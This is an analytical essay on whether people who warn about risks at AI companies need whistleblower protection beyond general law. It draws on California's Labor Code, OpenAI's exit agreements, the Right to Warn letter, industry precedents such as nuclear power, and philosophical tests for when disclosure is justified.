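# Whether and When AI Whistleblowing Should Be Treated Differently from Ordinary Corporate Whistleblowing

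## What ordinary whistleblower law protects and why AI workers asked for more

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone who may be able to act on it. An insider is anyone whose work gives them knowledge the public does not have, such as an employee, a former employee, a contractor or an outside tester. Many legal systems protect some of these people from punishment, because insiders often see a problem well before any regulator does and may keep quiet if they would lose their jobs for speaking up.

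Since 2024, some people who build and test artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that this protection does not fit their work. Most of them work or have worked at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Someone at such a company may learn that a model could do serious harm, that no law forbids its release, and that nobody outside the company can check the danger. Lawmakers, regulators and companies must decide whether warnings about such a model need their own rules or whether general whistleblower law, perhaps with amendments, is enough.

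### The ordinary case

Suppose an accountant finds her company booking sales that never took place. She reports this to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and the company fires her. The SEC is the channel, meaning the person or body that receives a disclosure. The firing is retaliation, as a demotion or pay cut would be. Her report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids her employer from punishing her for making it.

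LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, starts with an employee who notices that her employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. If she loses her job for it, she can typically sue or complain to a government agency, and she may win money or her old job back. The usual justification is that the public's interest in enforcing its laws outweighs some of the employer's freedom of contract. That justification relies on the employer having broken the law. To protect an employee who reports something dangerous but legal, a legislature needs another reason, most obviously public safety.

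Real disclosures often differ from the accountant's. The whistleblower may be an independent contractor, may go to a manager or a newspaper instead of the government, or may report something that isn't illegal. Any of these can leave the whistleblower unprotected, depending on which law applies.

### The American patchwork

The United States has no general federal statute protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has passed separate statutes for particular industries or subjects, such as railways or food safety, and some of these cover dangerous conditions as well as violations of law. There is no such federal statute for AI, though Senator Chuck Grassley and six colleagues proposed one, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in 2025.

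An employee whom no federal statute covers may still be protected by a state statute or, failing that, by the common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case. Courts typically forbid employers at least to fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established "public policy". Whistleblowing often qualifies when it makes the public safer or helps to enforce the law. But LawAI points out that the result depends so much on the court and the facts that a whistleblower often cannot predict it, even with a lawyer's help. This is a serious weakness, because an employee who is deciding whether to speak can confirm that she is protected only by losing her job and then suing.

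For AI workers the state that matters most is California, where most frontier companies have their headquarters. Its main whistleblower statute is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. In the text that FindLaw gives as of January 2025, the section protects an employee who discloses information to any of the following:

- a government or law enforcement agency;
- a person with authority over the employee;
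- another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem;
- a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

The list does not include the press or outside research groups. Within its limits, the section is strong. It applies to both private companies and public bodies, and it covers people whose job is to find and report problems, which matters for safety testers. It also forbids employers to retaliate against employees because they suspect them of having disclosed something or think they may do so, or because the employees refused to take part in a violation. An employer who breaks these rules owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, on top of other remedies, and a court can add legal fees. However, the section does not apply to actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets.

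The accountant would have a good case under section 1102.5. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. She can be protected even if she is wrong about the fraud, but she must have in mind some law that the company might have broken. Reports of unsafe working conditions are a partial exception. A workplace notice from CSUDH, a California state university, lists them too, but only "with reference to employee safety or health", so a danger to the general public does not count by itself.

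Some AI cases fall outside this protection. LawAI imagines a company whose own tests show that its model, after a little effort to bypass its safeguards, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests tells the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect that employee unless the release broke some law.

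In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a similar case involving cyberattacks, in which the company also misrepresents its test results in public. They concede that an enterprising prosecutor might bring successful charges after a disaster, because some US criminal laws are very broad. The false public statement may itself be the violation that an employee needs to report to be protected. The biological weapons example is a clearer test because the company accepts the risk without lying about it. The gap was fully open in 2024, but California has since narrowed it with SB 53, a 2025 law that protects some warnings of catastrophic risk from frontier models.

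### OpenAI's exit agreements

The dispute began in May 2024, when the news site Vox revealed the agreement OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign. Its nondisclosure clause barred them from revealing confidential information, and its non-disparagement clause barred them from criticising the company. Like many technology companies, OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over time. Departing employees who did not sign stood to lose equity that had already vested.

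Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* excerpts an account by Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who wrote that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that a former employee would breach the agreement by even acknowledging it. Bullock and Arnold add that the ban covered criticism based entirely on public facts. Nondisclosure agreements are standard at many technology companies, but some employees objected to the tie between silence and shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A California employment lawyer told Vox, as quoted in Business Insider, that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

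Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, left in 2024 and refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. In an online discussion started by the forum user simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity would probably have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. Even after refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

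OpenAI retreated within days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity. On 23 May the company told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. CNBC reported that OpenAI would also remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the obligation was mutual.

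If that assurance also applied to Kokotajlo, he had been ready to lose the $2 million but ultimately did not lose it. The agreements could still keep people silent without OpenAI ever enforcing them, because someone who believes that most of their family's wealth depends on silence has reason not to speak.

### A complaint under existing law

In July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements. A letter from their lawyer, dated 1 July, reached the press through Congress. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede people from communicating with the agency about possible securities violations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm behind the letter,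 lists four alleged breaches: the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and employees had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements secret, and give up the financial awards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and require it to inform past and current staff of their rights and correct its "culture of secrecy". An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Legal Dive responded that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights. In August, Senator Grassley wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how often employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024).

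None of this required a new law. The complainants treated OpenAI like any other company, subject to a rule that the SEC had already enforced against banks and contractors, which supports the view that general law can reach AI companies. But the rule only protects people's ability to report securities violations to the SEC. A tester who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has no such violation to report unless the company has also misled its investors.

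### The "Right to Warn" letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) addressed the tester's problem on 4 June 2024, a month before the SEC letter. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

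The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. In their view, the companies have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking to anyone except the companies themselves. The signatories said that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

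They asked companies, not legislatures, to commit to four things:

1. to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets;
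4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories qualified their fourth request, which is the boldest. They accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that concerns should first go through an adequate anonymous process once one existed. They held that employees should stay free to go to the public until then.

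The third and fourth requests depend on a distinction between trade secrets and other confidential information. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, a commentary on the letter by William Saunders, one of its signatories, defines a trade secret as information about how a system works that a competitor could use to replicate it. It defines confidential information as anything about the company that is not public, including internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. Under these definitions, many warnings would reveal no trade secrets. For example, a competitor could not use the news that a model failed a safety test to build the model.

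The signatories' claim about ordinary law was right about California's section 1102.5 but too broad for whistleblower law in general. Illinois protects employees in every industry who report in good faith a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and federal employees have a similar protection. The gap the signatories described still existed for most of the affected workers, because most worked in California.

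### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, before the controversy. In October it became the first frontier company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI, a group that campaigns on AI whistleblowing. That version of the policy (OpenAI, 2024) listed AI safety among the subjects staff could raise, but only as "violations of laws, regulation, or company policies". It treated a worry about a product launch that broke no rule as a concern about a "business or policy decision", which went to the team in charge. The policy thus covered roughly the same concerns as California's statute, plus violations of the company's own rules.

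Since the January 2026 revision, OpenAI (2026) has defined an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith concern that its technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. The concern need not involve a violation. Staff may also report to outside authorities, including Congress and the California Attorney General, without telling the company first.

OpenAI then handles the two kinds of report differently. For alleged misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator, and promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may escalate the matter to senior leadership or a board committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation, and sets no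 deadline for it. The company explains that people can disagree about safety in good faith. This is fair, because an investigator can establish whether someone forged an invoice, but whether a safeguard is good enough is a matter of judgement. Even so, a safety concern is easier to report than misconduct, but the procedure that follows is weaker.

OpenAI has met most of the letter's first request. It has met part of the second, since it has an anonymous line, but its own compliance team runs the line and the policy names no independent expert organisation. It has conceded little on letting staff speak to the public. The policy's examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", although an appendix for European staff notes that EU law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances. When OpenAI (2026) announced the revision, it added that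 revealing trade secrets remains forbidden, subject to the right to make protected disclosures. All of this is company policy, and OpenAI can change any part that the law does not already require.

### Four meanings of "different"

People who say that AI whistleblowing should be treated differently may be making any of four claims.

One is the moral claim that a person in an AI company may, or must, speak in circumstances where an accountant should keep a confidence. The possible harm might, for instance, be large enough to justify speaking on weaker evidence. This question is separate from what the law should protect. Someone can admire an employee who breaks a promise of secrecy on a strong hunch and still not want courts to protect everyone who does so, because that rule would also protect careless and vindictive people. It is just as coherent to hold a conventional view of when to speak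 and want stronger legal protection. The signatories of the 2024 letter held a fairly conventional view, that employees should go through proper processes first, reveal no more than necessary, and turn to the public if those processes fail. They thought existing law failed to protect people who did this.

The claim that has drawn most of the legislative attention concerns what a protected disclosure may be about. California's Section 1102.5 protects only reports of suspected violations of law. SB 53 and the proposed federal act also protect reports of certain dangers, but only for AI workers. Illinois protects all workers who report dangers, so a person can think California's rule is too narrow for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

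Which dangers workers may report is a separate question from who may receive the reports, and a law that covers more dangers may even allow fewer recipients. LawAI favours protecting reports of any substantial and specific danger, but suggests that if companies fear for their trade secrets, lawmakers could limit protection to reports made to a designated government office or hotline. The letter's signatories also wanted workers to be able to report to an independent expert body and, as a last resort, to the public. A legislator could agree with both about which dangers matter and with LawAI about who should receive the reports.

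Whistleblower laws also provide remedies for people who have suffered retaliation and, in some cases, incentives for people who have not yet spoken. Getting a job back with lost wages may be adequate for an accountant. For an employee in Kokotajlo's position, whose wealth lay mostly in company equity, it might leave the larger loss uncompensated, and California's $10,000 penalty would make little difference. The SEC also pays for useful information, and Bullock and Arnold count more than $2.2 billion in awards to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012. Someone might want an AI statute to protect equity firmly but offer no rewards, because fraud usually leaves records that an agency can use to check a claim, whereas a predicted danger may not.

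## Deciding whether an industry needs its own rules

Three questions help a legislature to choose between a separate law for AI companies and an amendment to its general whistleblower law.

1. What exactly does general law fail to protect?
2. Does some feature of the industry cause that gap?
3. Would an amendment to general law close the gap as well as an industry law would?

An answer to the first question has to name people or disclosures that the law leaves out. For example, California's section 1102.5 leaves out reports of dangers to the public that break no law. Saying that AI is dangerous is not enough. The second question matters because a gap may have little to do with the industry in which someone noticed it. Section 1102.5 also fails to protect a chemist who warns that a new, legal solvent will make the neighbours ill. Even when an industry does cause the gap, general law may be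 able to close it.

A general law can sometimes address a risk that is especially high in one industry. Katyal (2018), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that software companies came to rely on trade secrecy because patents and copyright protect algorithms poorly. Their employees therefore run a particular risk of being sued if they disclose how a product works. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 reduces that risk without being specific to software. It gives immunity to a person in any industry who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover a tester who has no suspected violation to report.

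### Nuclear power

Nuclear power looks most like AI among the industries that already have their own whistleblower laws. The technology is hard for outsiders to judge, an accident could harm many people, and the regulator depends on the workforce to find problems. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how the nuclear industry's law came about. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said it could investigate and punish a company for retaliating against a worker, but could not compensate the worker. Congress provided for compensation in 1978 with what is now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which lets the Department of Labor order the company to give the worker her job back, with lost pay.

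The gap in the law was real, but little about it was specific to the nuclear industry. The Senate committee's report, which the Department of Labor has reproduced, called the new section "substantially identical" to provisions in the clean air and clean water laws. Those provisions were modelled on earlier ones in labour relations and coal mine safety law. The Labor Department judges who hear these cases told GAO that they did not regard nuclear cases as unique. They applied precedents from other industries, generally without consulting the NRC. A general statute could have given nuclear workers the same remedy.

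A general statute could not so easily have supplied the other half of the nuclear system, the regulator's power to punish retaliation. A nuclear plant needs a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke it if the company retaliates against a whistleblower. In 1997 the commission could also fine a company up to $110,000 a day when senior managers were responsible. These penalties are a much bigger threat to a large company than one employee's back pay. An AI law could copy them only if lawmakers also gave some agency comparable power over AI companies.

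Both agencies could investigate the same firing, and managers complained to GAO that the process was slow and repetitive. Some also said that workers filed complaints to ward off layoffs or bad evaluations, though neither they nor the industry's association had figures on how often this happened. NRC investigators found no discrimination in 96 of the 106 cases they closed in fiscal year 1996. This is weak evidence of abuse, since a worker who cannot prove retaliation has not necessarily invented it. An NRC review team had concluded in 1994 that the system did not protect workers enough.

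### Aviation, rail, food and finance

Airline workers had no comparable federal protection for reporting safety violations until 2000, when Congress included one in AIR21, a law mainly about aviation funding and reform. The protection covers employees of air carriers and of their contractors and gives them 90 days to file a retaliation complaint, according to a chart from OSHA, the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation.

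Railway workers already had some protection but had to pursue their claims through arbitration. In 2007, in a law that carried out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission, Congress let them complain to the Labor Department instead. The rail statute also protects good-faith reports of hazardous conditions, which makes it a better precedent for AI than most of the others. Food workers gained protection for reporting violations of food law in the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, which followed several outbreaks of food poisoning, including one from peanut products in 2008 and 2009.

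Finance has two whistleblowing laws, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank. Sarbanes-Oxley passed in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. According to the Department of Labor's summary, it protects reports of securities fraud, other fraud against shareholders, and breaches of the SEC's rules. It applies to publicly traded companies in every industry, including those that make AI. Dodd-Frank passed in 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis. Its main addition was a requirement that the SEC pay people whose information leads to large penalties between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. There are good answers to the three questions for these rewards, because securities fraud is lucrative and well hidden, the SEC collects large penalties for it, and an ordinary employment statute produces no such pool of money to share.

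Most of the other provisions would fail on the third question. Airline mechanics and food inspectors, like most private-sector workers, lacked protection because Congress had never passed a general law. Congress instead legislated for individual industries as they drew its attention. These industries had a regulator whose rules a worker could report someone for breaking, and often a recent scandal as well.

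Congress has passed whistleblower protections for particular industries many times. OSHA enforced fourteen such statutes in 2005, by the Labor Department's count, and now enforces more than 20. Katyal counts over fifty federal statutes with some whistleblower protection. Congress covered nuclear power and food production even though neither was unlike every other industry, so supporters of an AI law do not have to show that AI is.

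Some supporters argue from this history. In *Calls Grow for Law Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Amintorabi (2025) reports the views of Sophie Luskin, a clerk at Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the firm behind the SEC complaint about OpenAI. Luskin cites protections for Wall Street, food safety and transport, and wants Congress to model an AI law on the Taxpayer First Act, which protects people who report tax violations. The precedents show that an AI law would be normal, but if a tax statute can serve as the template, little of the law's content is specific to AI. Most of the precedents also protect people who report breaches of existing rules, while AI workers are asking for protection when they report problems that no rule covers.

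### What fraud figures say about insiders

These laws all assume that insiders notice things that auditors and regulators miss. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, supports this assumption with the claim that, in other industries, whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits uncover 16.5%. It cites Katyal, who attributes the discovery of nearly 40% of fraud to "employee tips" and cites a 2017 article in the *San Francisco Chronicle*. The numbers match those in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *2016 Report to the Nations*, a survey in which the association's members described cases they had investigated.

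The guide's 40% figure for employee tips is about twice what the 2016 survey supports. In that survey, tips from all sources led to the discovery of 39.1% of the frauds, but employees supplied only 51.5% of the tips. Customers, suppliers and others supplied many of the rest. Multiplying the two percentages shows that employee tips exposed roughly 20% of the frauds, or somewhat more if staff also sent some of the anonymous tips. The newest edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases. Tips uncovered 43% of them and employees sent 55% of the tips, which gives about 24%, against 15% for internal audit. Employees still uncover more fraud than internal auditors, but the gap is much smaller than the guide's 40% to 16.5%.

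Neither survey measures the effect of legal protection, because both count tips whether or not any law protected the sender. The 2016 data do suggest that an easy way to report helps, since organisations with a hotline discovered 47.3% of their frauds through tips, compared with 28.2% for those without one. But large organisations are more likely to have a hotline and may differ in other ways too, so hotlines may not explain the whole difference.

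Whether any of this applies to warnings about AI is less clear. ACFE defines occupational fraud as enriching oneself by misusing the employer's resources, so the employer is the victim and usually has good reason to welcome the tip. A tester who says that a model is unsafe is often objecting to a decision by the company's leaders. The closest match in the data is fraud by executives and senior managers. In the 2016 survey, 20.4% of whistleblowers in those cases went first to law enforcement or a regulator, compared with 7.4% overall. ACFE suggests that fear of retaliation may explain the difference. If so, that is a reason to protect external reports when the complaint is about the company's leaders.

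Lawmakers would also want to know how often warnings turn out to be wrong, but they cannot learn this from a survey of confirmed frauds. With AI, it may be impossible to find out, because if a company releases a model over a tester's objections and no disaster follows, the tester may have been mistaken or the public may have been lucky. The fraud figures are fair evidence that insiders see things formal checks miss, but they don't show how many AI dangers whistleblowers would reveal or how reliable their warnings would be.

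### The case for one general law

Opponents of industry-specific whistleblower laws can point to the gaps between them. In 1991 a federal court dismissed the case of a man who had reported safety violations at the Hanford nuclear site, because he worked for a private contractor of the Department of Energy and the nuclear statute did not cover such contractors. Congress amended the statute the following year, as the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992) recounts. The amendments also made clear that the statute protected nuclear workers who complained to their own employer, a protection one federal appeals court had refused to recognize. But the Labor Department's staff noted that the question remained open under other statutes, so an engineer who told a manager about illegal air pollution might still have had no protection.

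Workers also have to find the right law quickly. A person who reports unsafe drinking water has 30 days to file a retaliation complaint, an airline worker has 90 and a nuclear worker has 180, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2019). PEER's *Whistleblower Provisions in More Than 20 Laws*, an advocacy group's guide for workers, warns of "VERY SHORT deadlines". Even within finance, an employee who tells only her manager about fraud may have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley but not under Dodd-Frank, whose protection the Supreme Court limited in 2018 to people who report to the SEC. An AI law would add another boundary, so an engineer who found a fault in an AI system for scheduling aircraft maintenance would have to work out whether aviation law, AI law or neither protected her.

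Careful drafting can reduce these problems. Ganz and Koch recommend that an AI law give workers at least three years to sue, require that they be told about their rights, and state that its protections add to existing ones. They also recommend that it repeat the protection for reporting violations of law, so that it covers people the older statute leaves out. These measures would help AI workers a good deal, but they would leave in place the 30-day deadline for complaints about drinking water.

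Another objection is that a law for frontier companies misses most of the people who work with AI and most of the harm it does. California's SB 53 protects only employees of frontier developers who are responsible for critical safety risks from retaliation. Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, two whistleblower lawyers, argue in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the law therefore leaves out most workers at AI companies. It also leaves out warnings about biased hiring software or damage to children's mental health, unless the harm reaches catastrophic scale. Gantt, a Harvard law student, gives the example of an employee who learns that a chatbot makes users emotionally attached to it and contributes to psychotic episodes. That would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it would count as a danger to public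 health under the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

All three writers want a broader AI law rather than reliance on general law, and the federal bill is much broader. Gantt reads it as covering employees and contractors well beyond the AI companies. A nurse who warned that her hospital was ignoring a dangerous AI diagnostic tool could presumably use it, but a nurse on the same ward who warned about a dangerous infusion pump would be protected only if some other law applied. The more of the economy an AI law covers, the harder it is to justify giving the second nurse less protection than the first.

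One answer is that regulators have written many rules for medical devices, so the second nurse can probably point to one that somebody has broken. Ganz and Koch make the general point that AI risks are new and legislation has not caught up. Because the AI industry is missing rules, a law that protects only reports of violations works especially badly there. This answers the second question well, but it does not settle the third, because a general law that protected reports of danger would help both nurses.

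Illinois and New York have laws that protect warnings of danger in every industry, and California could add a similar clause to section 1102.5. Since a general law can cover these warnings, I see no good argument in principle for a separate danger rule for AI.

The difficulty with a general law is getting it passed. New York's statute does not protect someone who works in San Francisco, and Congress has no general private-sector statute to amend. A bill that covers every employer in California will probably meet more opposition than one that covers a handful of AI developers. Luskin notes that recent whistleblower laws on particular subjects passed Congress unanimously or without controversy, and Gantt counts more than thirty senators from both parties in the Senate's whistleblower caucus. A legislator who prefers a general law can reasonably vote for an AI law because it is the one she can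 get. If her state later protects warnings of danger in every industry, that part of the AI law will be largely redundant.

### Which parts of an AI law are about AI

Ganz and Koch help to show how much of an AI law would really concern AI. They make about thirty recommendations and label only five of them as specific to AI:

- protect reports of dangers to public safety, health or national security, however the danger might arise;
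- cover outside organisations that assess or manage critical risks, and their employees;
- count equity as part of the pay that a whistleblower can recover;
- let workers on visas stay in the country temporarily if they lose their jobs for a disclosure;
- give the agencies that receive disclosures enough technical expertise to evaluate them.

They present the rest as good practice for any whistleblower law. These include the rules of proof, the ban on gag clauses and the protection of duty speech, meaning warnings a person gives as part of her job. They add that a legislature could put all their recommendations, including the five specific to AI, into either an AI bill or an amended general law. Koch founded the campaign group AIWI, so he is unlikely to have understated what is special about AI whistleblowing.

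Even these five may not all need rules specific to AI. New York already applies the danger standard to every industry. Equity and visas matter a great deal at AI companies, but also at other technology companies, and a general statute could address both. Outside evaluators make a stronger case for special rules. They do not work for the company whose model they test, so a law that only stops employers from punishing their own employees may not protect evaluators from retaliation by that company. Technical expertise is the most specific to AI of the five, but it has more to do with an agency's hiring and budget than with whistleblowers' rights. The agency needs people who can understand a model's test results whether the warning arrives under an AI law or a general one.

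## Weighing the size of the possible harm

Some supporters of special rules for AI whistleblowing argue from how bad the outcome could be. Investors may lose their savings if an accountant keeps quiet about false sales, but a great many people could die if an AI researcher keeps quiet about a model she rightly believes is dangerous. So perhaps she should speak up on evidence that would be too weak for an accusation of fraud. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about when an employee may or must break a confidence, but their standard examples are cars and rockets with known faults. Their theories fit less well when a researcher fears a catastrophe some years away and has seen nobody misbehave.

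### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the frontier company Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. According to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity by leaving. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, adds that he had spent a total of three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

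Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. He thought the companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, and he predicted systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power.

These are forecasts and a judgement about priorities. Neither report mentions a leaked document, an unpublished test result or a broken law. The nearest thing to inside information was his account of what people in the industry believed, which colleagues still at Anthropic soon confirmed under their own names. Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come within the next few years.

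Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Solender lists proposals for a special session, a select committee on AI, a mandatory "kill switch" in AI systems and, from Senator Bernie Sanders, a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The Republican leaders of the House showed no sign of planning anything broader than a bill on data centres. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

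The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would testify on 5 October at the request of New York City Council speaker Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to appear. Menin was also sponsoring a bill to give whistleblowers a share of the penalties recovered from AI companies.

### Whether a general warning is whistleblowing

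Coxon was probably not a whistleblower in the sense philosophers use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* lists five elements that are usually present: the speaker is an insider, the information is not public, it concerns illegal or immoral activity, the speaker goes around the normal chain of command, and the speaker is trying to solve the problem. Coxon had been an insider, went around the chain of command and wanted the companies to change course. But he revealed little that was not already public, and whether he exposed anything immoral depends on whether racing is immoral. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) defines a whistleblower more narrowly, as someone who reports wrongdoing in order to end "a particular harmful policy", whereas Coxon objected to the direction of a whole industry.

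In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, the philosopher Sissela Bok (1980) described whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organisation about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. She saw the act as combining dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation. In her view, whistleblowers must make sure of their facts because they are dissenting, should try other remedies first because they are turning on colleagues who trusted them, and must be fair to the particular people they accuse.

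A researcher who fears a future catastrophe clearly dissents, and her colleagues may well feel betrayed, but she may have nobody to accuse. Bok also wanted the danger to be concrete and either present or close. If a danger is remote, there is still time for ordinary debate, and it is hard to hold anyone responsible yet. An AI researcher could fairly answer that her field moves so fast that a danger two years away is already close, but that speed does not make a vague danger concrete.

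By these standards Coxon looks more like a dissenter who resigned in protest. Someone who reveals no secrets needs freedom from non-disparagement clauses and the right to keep the equity he has already earned, rather than a law that excuses disclosure. But a warning may be vague because the speaker has a duty of confidentiality. If the law protected specific disclosures, such a person could say which test a model had failed, and others could check.

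### De George's conditions

Richard De George, a business ethicist, developed the best-known test in 1981 while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces it. De George offered a "rule of thumb" that an engineer may go public about the safety of a product if:

- the product will do serious and considerable harm;
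- she has told her superiors about her concerns;
- having got nowhere with them, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

For her to have a duty to go public, two more things must be true:

- she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong;
- there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

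Suppose an AI researcher has taken her fears to her managers and then to the board, and neither has changed course. De George's criteria seem to permit her to speak publicly, since he requires documented evidence only where speaking is a duty. However, he writes about harm that a product *will* do, and she can only say that her company's model might do harm. If the model turns out to be harmless, it is unclear whether his criteria ever permitted her to speak.

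She almost certainly has no duty. An impartial observer could agree from the Pinto's crash tests that the tank was dangerous, but could read everything the researcher has read about superintelligence and still side with the company, because experts who share the evidence disagree about what it means. The tester in the first section, whose company's results show that a model helps people make biological weapons, is much more likely to meet the evidence condition. She might still struggle to show that going public would prevent the harm, since another company could release a similar model.

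A later wording of the test is easier for her to meet, which helps when a release is days away. In the version TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives engineering students, she needs only "good reason to believe" that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost. She also doesn't have to go through every internal procedure if the danger to others or herself makes that unreasonable.

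Some people suffer a good deal more than others for speaking up. Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, criticises De George's theory for assuming a standard whistleblower who can safely complain to management. People with long service and high status have more leverage and often suffer less for using it, so Kenyon would expect more of them. At an AI company, this would put a heavier duty on a famous senior scientist than on a new hire whose visa depends on the job.

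De George's approach assumes that disclosure needs a justification, usually because employees owe their employer some loyalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers deny this because they see employment as only an exchange of labour for money. If they are right, the researcher needs less justification for speaking, but she would still have to justify breaking any promise of confidentiality she had made.

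### Davis's objections and his alternative

The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that De George's theory conflicts with what people know about real whistleblowers. He pointed to three paradoxes. Whistleblowers usually suffer badly for speaking up, so a duty to speak only when the personal risk is reasonable would hardly ever arise. Some of the most admired whistleblowers exposed a wrong but prevented no harm. And whistleblowers fail so often that few can have had good reason to expect success.

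Davis tested his ideas against the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly testified before a presidential commission after the shuttle had exploded and its crew had died. His testimony could not save them, and saying that he was preventing a false historical record from harming anyone stretches the word "harm" somewhat. Yet most people think he was right to testify.

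Defenders of De George reply that Davis misreads both the theory and the cases. They could say that De George's conditions are sufficient for a duty but not necessary, so Boisjoly could still have had one. That is hard to reconcile with De George's statement that the two extra conditions "have to be fulfilled". The objection about failure seems the most relevant to AI, where one person speaking out has little hope of stopping several companies at once.

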